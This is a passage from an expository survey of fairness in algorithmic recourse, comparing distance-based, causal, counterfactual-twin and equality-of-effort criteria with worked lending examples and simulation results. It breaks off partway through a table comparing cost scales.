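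Sharma and Paydarfar point out that a recourse gap can close because the boundary moves towards the group that is further away or because it moves away from the closer group. In their experiments, too heavy a penalty pushed everyone into the accepted class, which left no gap because nobody needed recourse. A lender would presumably prefer to close the gap by making approval harder to reach.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that only approving everyone or refusing everyone would equalise recourse exactly. By this criterion, the credit card company would do much better to refuse nearly everyone than to approve nearly everyone. If it raised its cut-off to $40,000 above the average income, it would approve about 2% of group 0 and almost nobody in group 1. Rejected people in the two groups would be $40,000 and $41,100 short on average, so the gap would shrink from $8,000 to about $1,100. If it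 instead lowered the cut-off to $40,000 below the average, it would approve nearly everyone, but the gap among the few it still rejected would be about $5,200.

The penalty for mistakes in training normally prevents anything so extreme, because a classifier that refuses nearly everyone makes many mistakes. But this protection depends on λ being modest. Gupta and colleagues tried values of λ up to 100 and chose the one that gave the smallest gap, so their procedure did not weigh accuracy against fairness.

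### A boundary that reversed

Bell and colleagues found a worse outcome when they simulated the method with people who apply repeatedly for a limited number of places. Each simulated applicant had two features, and higher values of both were supposed to be better. In one experiment, the boundary drifted. At the start, rejected applicants needed to increase the first feature, but by the fifteenth round they needed to decrease both, as if a student had to get worse marks to win a place.

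The researchers illustrate this reversal with a single run, which does not show how often such reversals happen. They left the method out of their main comparison because of the reversal, but they did run the method with ten random seeds in each of twelve settings. They divided the effort of the disadvantaged group's successful applicants by that of the advantaged group's. In two settings the average ratio was negative, which should be impossible for a measure of effort and suggests that the problem was not confined to one run.

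The criterion's geometry partly explains the reversal. With a flat boundary, the average rejected members of the two groups must have the same score. Suppose that a lender uses only income and debt, and that the average rejected member of one group has $4,000 less income and $2,000 more debt than that of the other. If income counts in an applicant's favour, the scores can be equal only if each dollar of debt raises the score twice as much as a dollar of income. Any rule that rewards income and penalises debt leaves the disadvantaged group further from approval. The only other way to equalise the scores without penalising income is to ignore both features.

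Something similar applies to the simulation, where the disadvantaged group's weaker applicants started lower on both features. Exact equality would then require the boundary to reward one feature and penalise the other. This does not explain why both features eventually reversed, but it shows that the drift was not just a programming error. When one group is behind on every feature a lender can sensibly use, a flat boundary can equalise the average distances only by penalising a feature it should reward. A curved boundary, or a feature on which the disadvantaged group is ahead, gives the method more ways to avoid this.

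### Distances that ignore consequences

Even a gap of zero may not mean equal effort, because the distance is calculated as if each feature could change without affecting the others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues object that a rise in income, for example, will probably increase a person's savings as well. The applicant who is six points short would need $6,000 of extra income if nothing else changed. If the applicant uses a quarter of any extra income to pay off debt, $4,000 is enough, because it adds four points directly and the $1,000 reduction in debt adds two more. Suppose members of one group can usually pay off debt like this, while members of another have to spend the extra money on rent. Two applicants with the same profile, one from each group, would be the same distance from the boundary, so the criterion would count their recourse as equal, but the applicant from the second group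 would need to earn $2,000 more.

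## Including the knock-on effects of an action

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings total at least $100,000. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and savings of $30,000 is $30,000 short. If effort is the number of dollars the applicant must add, and income and savings change independently, the least effort needed is $30,000. But most people save part of what they earn. If each extra dollar of income adds 50 cents to savings, raising income by $20,000 also adds $10,000 to savings, which is enough for approval. The distance to the decision boundary therefore overstates this applicant's effort by half.

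*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 could qualify by raising their salary to $100,000 or their balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance. By the paper's measure of effort, the raise takes about half as much as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

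Knock-on effects can also make a route to acceptance longer. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. A raise of 0.5 would be enough if spending stayed the same, but if spending rises by α for each unit of extra income, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5 / (1 − α). Someone who spends half of any raise needs a raise of 1, and someone who spends all of it will never qualify by earning more.

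### Equations for causes

Researchers describe these links with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each feature:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the feature's direct causes and Uᵢ for unobserved factors that also affect it. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. A causal graph shows the same links as arrows from causes to effects. The applicant's model has two equations:

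income := U₁

savings := 0.5 × income + U₂

Here U₁ covers everything that determines income, and U₂ covers influences on savings other than income, such as thrift or an inheritance.

An action is an intervention on this model that replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Raising income to 6, written do(income := 6), also changes savings. Setting savings to 6 leaves income at 4, because the equation for income does not include savings.

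Working out what an action would do for a particular person takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the unobserved factors from the person's current profile. The applicant has U₁ = 4 and U₂ = 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.
2. Action: replace the equation for the feature that the person changes, so that income := 6.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else with the same unobserved factors. Savings become 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4.

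The first step makes the answer specific to the applicant. Someone with the same income but savings of 1 has U₂ = −1, and the same raise would bring their savings to 2.

### The cheapest intervention

Causal recourse, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera define it, is the cheapest intervention that leads to approval:

minimise cost(A; x) over all feasible interventions A with h(x_A) = +1

Here x_A is the profile that the three steps produce for a person with profile x after intervention A. In the earlier version by Ustun and his co-authors, the new profile was just the old one plus the changes.

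Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove two results. First, people who make only the changes listed in the nearest approved profile will in general end up with that profile only if those changes affect no other feature. Second, the intervention requiring the least effort never requires more effort than a feasible action copied from the nearest approved profile.

The second result is compatible with the spending example, where the knock-on effect doubled the raise needed, because the applicant in that example can change only income. If the applicant could also hold spending at 0.5, a raise of 0.5 would be enough, and the calculation would count no effort for the restraint because spending had not changed. The three researchers acknowledge that keeping a feature where it is can take effort. Distance therefore overstates effort when side effects help people, and understates it when side effects hurt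 them and are hard to prevent.

A causal model also separates features that people can act on directly from features that change only as a result of other changes. For example, nobody can set their own credit score, but paying off debt may improve it. People can also differ in how they are able to change the same feature. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, point out that some people can increase their savings directly, perhaps by selling possessions, while others can do it only by earning more.

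The total also depends on how the intervention is modeled. Suppose the applicant earns one more unit and also borrows one unit from family to put into savings. If the intervention sets savings at 4, it cuts the link between income and savings, and the total is 5 + 4 = 9. An additive intervention preserves that link, so the applicant still saves half of the extra income, savings reach 4.5, and the total is 9.5. The additive kind is more realistic here, since borrowing from family is no reason to stop saving.

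To show how much this could matter, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera used German credit records and a model in which age and sex affect the size of a loan, which in turn affects how long it takes to repay. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest approved profile was the same man six years older. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. Across 50 rejected people, actions copied from the nearest approved profile took on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions with one classifier and 65% more with another. The second proof guarantees the direction of this result, but its size depends on equations that the researchers fitted to the data themselves, and they could not check whether either kind of advice would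 have worked.

### Comparing groups by causal cost

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use causal recourse to rewrite the distance criterion. For each rejected person, they compute r, the cost of the cheapest intervention. They average r over the rejected members of each group and take the largest gap between any two groups:

Δ = max | r(Gₐ⁻) − r(Gₐ′⁻) | over all pairs of groups a and a′

Recourse is fair by this criterion when Δ is zero. If no feature that people can change affects any other, this reduces to the distance criterion. The model includes the protected attribute as a possible cause of other features, so the equation for savings can differ between groups.

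Suppose that all the rejected members of two groups have an income of 4 and savings of 3. Members of group 1 save half of any extra income, while members of group 0 save none because their rents are high. Everyone is three units from approval, so there is no gap under the distance criterion. But the cost of recourse is 2 in group 1 and 3 in group 0, so Δ is 1.

The distance criterion can also show a gap when both groups need the same effort. If the rejected members of group 0 were only two units short, recourse would take an effort of 2 in both groups. The distance criterion would still show a gap of one unit, and a lender that trained its classifier to close that gap would make the effort unequal.

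In the first case the lender treats identical profiles identically and the gap comes from rents, but the lender's rule affects the size of the gap. If the rule gives savings a weight of w and income a weight of 1, each extra unit of income is worth 1 + 0.5w points to someone in group 1 and one point to someone in group 0. People in both groups can also add to their savings directly, which is worth w points per unit. The two groups need equal effort to make up the same shortfall in points only if w is zero or at least 2. With a weight of zero, the lender would ignore whatever savings reveal about the ability to repay. With a weight of 2 or more, gaining points by adding to savings directly would take no more effort than gaining them by earning more in either group, but the lender would have to count savings at least twice as heavily as income. This is an example of Popoola and Sheppard's observation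 that causal links make fair recourse harder to achieve.

The causal criterion is still an average over rejected people, so it can mislead in the same ways as the average distance.

### When the model is wrong

Causal recourse usually assumes that researchers know the causal graph, meaning which features affect which, and that no hidden factor affects two features at once. Suppose the second assumption fails because family wealth both helps people into well-paid jobs and gives them savings. The data might then show savings rising by half a unit for each unit of income, although a one-unit raise would add only 0.2. The applicant who follows the advice to earn two more units would reach 9.4 and be refused again.

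Even with both assumptions in place, the equations themselves remain uncertain. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work without knowing the true equations, however much data they have. An example from Plečko and colleagues shows why. To give their variables a meaning, suppose that X records whether someone has taken a course (1) or not (0), that W is a test score, and that the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 1. Here are two possible equations for the score:

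W := X + U

W := U for people who have not taken the course, and 1 − U for people who have

U follows a bell curve centred on zero, so U and −U are equally likely. The two equations therefore predict the same distribution of scores as each other, both with the course and without it, and researchers couldn't tell them apart even with a randomised trial. But for a person who scored 0.5 without the course, the first equation predicts that they would score 1.5 with it and be approved, while the second predicts that they would score 0.5 and be refused again.

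Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven features, including income, savings and education, to measure how often advice based on estimated equations fails. They had written the true equations themselves, so they could check whether each piece of advice would lead to approval. The table shows how often it did and, in brackets, the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges.

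| Equations behind the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| Straight lines fitted to data | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| Curves fitted to data | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
| Many possible curves, with a safety margin | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Average effect on similar people, with a safety margin | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

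When the lender used logistic regression, advice based on straight lines failed for four people out of five, although it took almost the same effort as the advice that worked. This is probably because the action that takes the least effort brings people exactly to the decision boundary, so a small error in the equations leaves them just short. The last two methods allow for such errors by requiring the predicted score to clear the cut-off by a margin, which is larger when the prediction is less certain. The first of them considers many curves that fit the data. The second drops assumptions about the form of the equations and uses the average effect on people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged. Both work much better, but people have to do more. With logistic regression, the first method required 14% more effort and the second 50% more.

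These methods still need the right causal graph, and data alone often cannot identify it. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest way to get a mortgage under either graph fails under the other, and only a more demanding action on both features works under both. The researchers then simulated 1,000 rejected people with 20 features and 20 graphs that fitted the data equally well. When they required advice to work under every graph, they found advice for 341 people, and it actually worked for 251. When they required it to work under only 16 of the 20 graphs, they found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184, even though all 436 pieces of advice had passed a fresh check against the estimated models. Li and colleagues still assume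 that there are no hidden common causes.

Plečko and colleagues object to a different part of the calculation, the prediction step. It keeps a person's unobserved factors the same, but some of them will have changed by the time the person applies again. In their example, a student who skipped the teaching assistants' office hours scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending would add one point, so the three-step computation predicts a pass. But the score also depends on sleep and stress, which will be different at the second attempt. Allowing for this, the student's chance of passing is only 50%. Predictions for someone who reapplies for a loan after a year may be unreliable for a similar reason.

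Errors in the model also affect comparisons between groups. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data in which some features had curved effects on others. For one classifier, fitting straight lines gave a gap between groups of 0.43 when the true gap was 0.22. For another, fitting curves gave 0.03 when the true gap was 0.07. They found no clear pattern in the direction of the errors but consider underestimates more worrying, presumably because an auditor would miss unfair recourse.

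Using distance amounts to assuming a causal model in which every link is zero, so it is not a safer choice. For the applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3, the true cost is 2 and the distance is 3. Any estimate of the savings rate between zero and one would give a cost between 1.5 and 3, which is closer to the true cost than the distance is. Comparing groups is harder, because the estimates may be wrong by different amounts for each group. If both groups really save half of any extra income but an auditor estimates 30% for one and 70% for the other, recourse will seem to cost 2.3 in the first group and 1.8 in the second. An auditor should therefore compute the gap for a range of plausible savings rates, and be cautious about blaming the lender for a gap that appears under only some of them.

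## Would the same person face the same effort in another group?

A group average can hide unequal treatment. If switching groups would make approval easier for half of a group's members and harder for the rest, the differences can cancel out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore proposed a second causal criterion, which compares the effort each person faces with the effort they would have faced if their protected attribute had been different. They modelled it on counterfactual fairness, a criterion for decisions.

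### Decisions that would not change

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. To find out what would have happened, they use the same three steps as causal recourse, but the intervention changes the protected attribute instead of income or savings. The resulting profile is the person's counterfactual twin. The condition is then

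P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. The left side is the probability of decision y for a person with features x in group a. The right side is the probability for the same person with their group changed to a′. If the classifier gives a plain yes or no and the model fixes the unobserved factors exactly, the condition just means that people and their twins get the same decision.

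Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red. Members of one race also drive red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. A calm driver of that race may own a red car when they would have owned a blue one had they been of another race, so the surcharge is not counterfactually fair. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem. An insurer that knows both the driver's race and the car's colour can estimate how aggressive the driver is, but one that knows only the colour will mistake the effect of race on car colour for aggression.

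### The same cost for a person and their twin

The individual criterion applies this idea to the cost of recourse. Let v be a person's profile, vₐ their twin in group a, and r the cost of the cheapest intervention that leads to approval, which is zero for anyone already approved. Then

Δ_ind = max | r(v) − r(vₐ) | over all people v and all groups a

Recourse is individually fair when Δ_ind is zero. Because Δ_ind is the largest gap, not the average, the criterion fails if even one person's twin would face more or less effort than that person.

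Take the lender that approves anyone whose income and savings total 10, and the applicant in group 1 with an income of 4 and savings of 3. Suppose members of group 1 save half their income, so savings := 0.5 × income + U₂, while members of group 0 spend that money on rent, so savings := U₂. The applicant's U₂ is 1, so their twin in group 0, with the same income and U₂, has savings of only 1. The applicant needs to earn 2 more, because the raise also adds to savings. The twin needs to earn 5 more, so the gap in effort is 3.

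A real member of group 0 with an income of 4 and savings of 3 would need 3 more. That person isn't the applicant's twin, because their U₂ is 3. They may have inherited money, for example. Comparing the applicant with this lookalike would show a gap of only 1, because it would ignore the savings the applicant could not have built up in group 0.

### Equal averages, unequal twins

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove by a small example that equal group averages do not guarantee individual fairness. Their example has one feature, X, one unobserved factor, U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two equations:

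X := U in group 1

X := 1 − U in group 0

The classifier accepts people with X = 1. For example, suppose that half of all pupils learn best from lectures (U = 1) and half from discussion (U = 0). Group 1's schools lecture and group 0's schools hold discussions, and pupils pass an exam only if the teaching suits them. An employer hires everyone who passed.

Half of each group passes, and every rejected person needs a pass to be accepted. The average effort is therefore the same in both groups, whether measured by distance or by causal cost. But every rejected person's twin in the other group went to the kind of school that suited them and got the job, so the rejected person would have needed no effort in that group.

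The employer also satisfies demographic parity, but not counterfactual fairness. However, if the unobserved factors have the same distribution in every group, a counterfactually fair classifier must accept every group at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) treats the two criteria as nearly equivalent, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The exam example supports the second view, since acceptance rates can be equal even when every twin gets a different decision.

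The example of the credit card company with unequal spreads of income shows that counterfactual fairness guarantees none of the three recourse criteria. Applicants' incomes follow the equation X := (2 − A) × U, where A is the group. Changing the group doubles or halves a person's distance from the average but never moves them across it, so everyone gets the same decision as their twin in the other group. But a person in group 1 who is $6,700 short of approval has a twin in group 0 who is $13,500 short. The company therefore fails the individual criterion as well as both group criteria.

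This depends on the company giving a plain yes or no. If it used a score that rose smoothly with income, such as 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), these two people would score 0.34 and 0.21, and the score would not be counterfactually fair.

The answer also depends on the equation for income. Suppose group 0's incomes followed X := −2U instead. They would form the same bell curve, but everyone the company rejects would have a twin it accepts. With the same customers, the company would go from satisfying counterfactual fairness to violating it for everyone. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that no data, not even experimental data, can settle which of many such equations is right.

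Individual fairness implies the other criteria under some conditions. Approved people have a cost of zero and rejected people do not, so if costs match for every pair of twins, the decisions must match too. Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, accordingly describe counterfactual fairness as a necessary condition for individually fair recourse. When costs match, they depend only on the unobserved factors, so the average causal cost is also equal across groups if those factors have the same distribution in each.

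### Limiting what the classifier uses

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair if three conditions hold:

- The classifier uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly.
- A person and their twin can take the same actions.
- Each action costs them the same.

The result holds because changing the protected attribute doesn't change the features the classifier uses, and any action changes those features in the same way for both twins. The successful action that takes the least effort is therefore the same for both, and it takes them the same effort. In the savings example, a lender could meet the first condition by looking only at income.

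The other two conditions may fail even then. The researchers mention groups that the law bars from certain jobs, or that other people discourage from applying for a certificate. Twins could then need the same qualification when only one can get it. Real classifiers also have few features left to use, because sex, race and age affect so much of a person's life. When Kusner and colleagues tried to predict law students' first-year grades, they judged that race and sex had affected every available feature, including entrance exam scores.

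Both papers suggest using the unobserved factors instead. The lender could replace savings with U₂, the part of savings that does not come from income or group. The applicant and their twin both have U₂ = 1, so they would look the same to the lender. For the law students, Kusner and colleagues estimated the part of each student's grades and exam score that race and sex did not explain, and predicted from that. The typical error rose only slightly, from 0.873 with all the features to 0.918, but the fairness of the predictions depends entirely on the assumed causal model.

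### Five kinds of classifier compared

To see how the criteria behave, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated people with three features, one of which was independent of group. The features did not affect each other in one dataset, affected each other linearly in a second, and nonlinearly in a third. The researchers trained classifiers on 500 people at a time, then looked for the largest gap between twins among 50 rejected people from each group. A gap of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of any feature.

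The table gives the range of results across the three datasets, first when the true rule for who deserved acceptance was a flat boundary and then when it was curved.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy, flat | Largest twin gap, flat | Accuracy, curved | Largest twin gap, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and group | 86.5–89.5% | 1.63–2.32 | 90.5–91.1% | 1.00–1.40 |
| All features, without group | 86.4–89.5% | 1.80–2.79 | 90.6–91.4% | 0.92–1.66 |
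| All features and group, trained to equalise average distance | 66.3–68.1% | 0.78–1.50 | 90.1–90.7% | 1.15–1.64 |
| The one feature that group does not affect | 65.3–67.4% | 0 | 58.4–66.7% | 0 |
| That feature and the unobserved factors | 86.5–89.6% | 0 | 90.1–91.1% | 0 |

Hiding group membership from the classifier did not reliably shrink the gaps. The method of Gupta and colleagues, in the third row, left large gaps between twins and also lost accuracy with a flat boundary. When it could use a boundary of any shape on the same data, its accuracy recovered to 86% on the dataset with independent features but was only 61% and 58% on the other two. Only the last two rows, which meet the conditions of the proof, have no gap.

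The accuracies in the last row are an upper limit, because the researchers gave those classifiers the true unobserved factors, which a real lender would have to estimate. Fairness may therefore reduce a real lender's accuracy, even though it seems not to here. People rejected by these classifiers could also change only one feature instead of three, because the simulation treated the unobserved factors as fixed. In practice, a lender that re-estimated these factors when someone reapplied would credit them for adding directly to their savings, so they might still have that option.

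The classifiers in the last row still showed gaps in average causal cost between groups, of up to 0.90 with flat boundaries. The true gap for these classifiers must be zero, because the unobserved factors had the same distribution in both simulated groups. The measured gaps must therefore come from the particular people sampled or from the approximate search for the lowest-cost action. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead take them to mean that individual fairness does not ensure group fairness.

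### A case study with income records

The same researchers then used Adult, a set of over 45,000 American census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000. They treated sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (American or not) as protected attributes, which gave eight groups. Their classifier did not use these attributes and was 78.4% accurate. They took the causal graph from earlier research and fitted its equations with neural networks. They then computed recourse for ten rejected people from each group and for each person's seven twins.

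The largest gap between groups in average distance was 0.89, between older American men and older non-American women. The largest gap in causal cost was 33.32, between older American women and older non-American women. The cost gap between a person and their twins averaged 24.32 and was 61.53 at its largest.

The largest gap in effort was for an older, married non-American woman who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week in sales without pay. Her easiest way to get a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, an effort of 67.0. Her twin, the same person modelled as an older American man, had more education and worked as a cleaner, and his easiest way was to get a professional degree, an effort of 5.5.

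These costs are hard to compare as measures of effort, because the cost function adds up changes in each feature's own units. The woman's cost of 67 is the 67 extra hours she would have to work each week, while her twin's cost is about five or six steps on a scale of education levels. By this measure, getting a professional degree is as easy as working six more hours a week. If the researchers had measured both changes as shares of each feature's range, hers would have been about twice as large as his, instead of twelve times as large. The group gap of 33.32 probably has the same problem, since most of the high-cost routes they list involve working 92 hours a week.

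The study also gives little idea of how unequal recourse really is. It had only ten people per group, and nobody knows the true equations, so the researchers could not check whether any of the advice would work. They call the study preliminary. Older non-American women were the worst off by both distance and causal cost, but which group had the easiest route depended on the measure.

### Advice that works for every twin

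Ehyaei and colleagues change the advice without changing the classifier. They start from robust recourse, which recommends only actions that would still work if the person's profile were slightly different. They define the difference between two values of a protected attribute as zero, so a person's twins count as slight variations of that person, however much their other features differ. An action is then robust only if it also works for all the twins.

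If the other permitted variations shrink towards nothing, the cost of the recommended action becomes

max r(vₐ) over all groups a

which is the cost facing the twin with the hardest route. Everyone therefore gets the same recommendation as their twins. In the savings example, the applicant needs 2 more and the twin needs 5, so the lender would advise both to find 5.

This equalises effort by asking more of the person with the easier route, without making anyone else's easier. That person could also ignore the advice, since the lender would still approve them after a raise of 2. Gupta and colleagues rejected a similar approach to group averages for that reason. The guarantee also covers only people whose twins get the same decision, so it leaves out those whose group determines whether they are approved, who have the strongest complaint.

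They argue for changing the advice because classifiers are hard to fix. They prove that when the causal equations and the classifier both add up weighted features, recourse can be individually fair only if the protected attribute has no overall effect on the score. This is the case if the classifier ignores every feature that the attribute affects, or if the effects happen to cancel out. In their simulations with ordinary recourse, the largest gap in effort between twins was between 0.55 and 3.4 times the average effort. In over 195,000 Californian records from 2018, they found that women tended to need more effort than their male twins to get a prediction of high income.

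### Can race or sex change on its own?

All these methods assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex and recompute the rest. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, object that it is often unclear what such a change would be. A causal model has to be modular, meaning that a change to one variable's equation leaves the other equations alone. But census categories such as birthplace, race and ethnicity often help to define one another, so nobody can change one and leave the rest alone. (Loftus also worked on the original paper on counterfactual fairness.)

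*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related objection. Before anyone can compute a twin, they have to decide which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. That includes deciding whether the woman in the Adult study would still have moved to America if she had been a man, and whether she would have married the same kind of person. These answers can't come from the computation, because they are part of the model it starts from.

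Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, "changing someone's race" is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make all of them at once. Experimenters already make one of them when they put different names on identical job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives.

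This reply works well for decisions that depend directly on race. A lender that approves a file under one name and refuses it under another is treating the same applicant differently, and we can see that without a theory of race. The reply is much weaker for recourse, where the twin has different savings, schooling and work because they have lived a different life. Kusner and colleagues also argue that if race is protected, the mother's race should be too, so the twin would need different parents. It's then hard to say in what sense the twin is the same person.

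Group-level claims still make sense despite this objection. It is reasonable to say that hiring discrimination has left one group with lower savings, and to estimate by how much, but much less reasonable to say that a particular woman would have needed exactly 61.53 fewer units of effort as an American man. Kusner and colleagues point to methods for working with several competing causal models, and an auditor could similarly report the size of the gap under each. A gap that appears under all of them would be much more convincing.

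### Comparing people who are alike

Another answer is to compare real people. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, start with a woman who wants to know how much she must raise her credit score to have, say, an 80% chance of a loan, and whether similar men would have to raise theirs as much. Let T be the feature that she can change and γ the chance that she wants. The level that a group of people needs is

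Ψ(γ) = the smallest t for which E[Y(t)] ≥ γ

where E[Y(t)] is the share of the group that would get the good outcome if everyone in it had T = t. The researchers find people similar to her, split them by sex, and compute Ψ for each half. Effort is equal if the two levels match. This is a version of situation testing, a legal technique that looks for discrimination by comparing similar people from different groups.

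They tested the method on the Adult records, with education, grouped into five levels, as the feature to change. For a 70% chance of a high income, men needed some college or an associate degree, and women needed at least a bachelor's degree. These results come from a causal model, one of their three estimation methods. Under another, even women with a bachelor's degree or more had only a 49% chance, so no amount of education would get them to 70%.

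Unlike fair recourse, their comparison uses the outcomes in the data rather than a classifier's decisions, so the result describes the labour market, not any particular lender. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both education and income, and counts a step between levels of education as the same effort for everyone. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) adds that a single feature seldom captures the whole difference between two groups. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019), written in parallel, includes a measure that compares how much groups can gain on average from a fixed amount of effort.

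Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, bring the idea back to classifiers and let people change several features. For each person, they collect similar people from both groups, find the causal intervention that would get each rejected one accepted with the least effort, and divide one group's average effort by the other's. A ratio of 1 means equal effort. They also compare the share of people in each group who have any recourse, because the averages leave out people who have none.

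They criticise the twin criterion for finding "maximal unfairness" whenever a rejected person's twin has already been approved. Such a case is unfair, but the criterion cannot separate an unfair decision from unfair recourse. Comparing similar people who were all rejected isolates any unfairness in the recourse.

The weakness of this approach is that group membership may already have shaped the features that make people similar. In the savings example, the method would match the applicant with the person in group 0 who has the same savings, and so find a gap of 1 instead of 3. The linear causal equations that Raimondi and colleagues fitted may miss even that smaller gap. In such equations a raise has the same knock-on effects in both groups, so two people who differ only in group need the same effort to be accepted unless the classifier uses group directly. Raimondi and colleagues' ratio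 would then reflect only the remaining differences between people who are roughly alike.

### Changing the starting point instead of the group

Bynum and colleagues propose keeping the person's group unchanged. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every causal equation as it is and work back from a different decision to the different starting conditions that would have led to it. An intervention on group instead changes the group and works forwards to the decision.

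They first divide the unobserved factors into those that a person could change and those that they could not. They then choose an opportunity set S, the changeable features that matter morally for the decision. For each person, they simulate many alternative starting points and keep those that lead to the outcome y*. Opportunity is equal for this person if

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, this person) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*)

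The asterisks mark the simulated alternatives. The person's ways of reaching each outcome must be distributed like those of the population as a whole.

Their example is an employer that hires anyone who is in the majority group or has a qualification score above zero. Suppose scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. A majority applicant is hired with any score, so the scores that would get them hired average zero. A minority applicant is hired only with a score above zero, so the scores that would get them hired average 0.80. The criterion shows that the minority applicant has fewer ways to be hired, without requiring anyone to imagine them in the majority group.

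The results depend heavily on what counts as an opportunity. In one set of simulated job applicants, qualifications were balanced across age groups, and every model that ignored age and circumstances related to age met the individual criterion. In another set, circumstances related to age had affected one qualification, and no model met the criterion, not even one that decided at random. With law school data, a counterfactually fair model and a random one both met the criterion when the opportunity set held only the unobserved factors behind grades and exam scores, but no model did once the set included the exam score itself.

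Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing whatever caused the imbalance. They may be right, but a test that even a lottery fails cannot show whether an employer's rule is at fault, because the test measures the rule and the applicants' circumstances together.

Their measure of effort also differs from the cost of recourse because it uses the distance from a person's current features to all the alternatives that would have succeeded, not just the closest one. A minority applicant with a score of −0.1 needs to gain only 0.1 to get the job, but if the alternatives follow the same bell curve as before, the successful ones are on average 0.9 away. The method allows more weight on nearby alternatives, which would shrink this difference, but someone would have to decide how much.

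## When people face different costs or have no route at all

Every criterion discussed so far needs a cost function, but researchers rarely have evidence for the ones they use. A different cost function can create a gap between groups or remove one, just as different units would have shrunk the largest gap in the Adult study.

### Distances, weights and percentiles

The weighted distance that Wachter and her co-authors recommended doesn't depend on the units of each feature, as raw distance does, but neither measure accounts for where people start. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the example of two people whom a bank tells to earn $700 more a month. One earns $8,000 a month and the other $1,200. The distance is the same for both, but the raise is 9% of the first salary and 58% of the second.

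The percentile-shift costs of Ustun and colleagues do depend on the starting point. Let Qⱼ(v) be the share of the population whose value for feature j is no higher than v. For audits, they recommend the maximum percentile shift:

cost = max |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)| over all features j

For choosing what to advise, they recommend the total log-percentile shift:

cost = Σ |log[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ))]|

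Their paper omits the absolute value signs from the second formula, which would give a rise in income a negative cost. With the signs included, moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a cost of 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69.

The researchers used the first formula to compare two credit models, one trained on people of all ages and the other on the same records without anyone under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of people. To be approved, the median young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second.

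Percentile costs can misstate how hard a change is. The maximum shift counts only the largest change, so moving five features by 20 percentiles each has the same cost as moving one by 20. Beretta also objects that these costs are symmetric: going from three credit cards to two has the same cost as going from two to three, even though closing an account takes a phone call while opening one takes a lender's approval. The percentile difference between two incomes measures the share of people who earn amounts between them, which may have little to do with how hard it is to get from one to the other.

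### One gap on several scales

In the credit card example, group 0's incomes have twice the standard deviation of group 1's. Rejected people in both groups are short by an average of 0.80 of their own group's standard deviation, so measuring the shortfall in those units removes the gap between the groups. The table gives the average shortfall on this scale and four others, assuming the groups are the same size.

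| Scale | Group 1 | Group 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $8,000 | $16,000 | 2 |
| Standard deviations of everyone's income | 0.50 | 1.01 | 2 |
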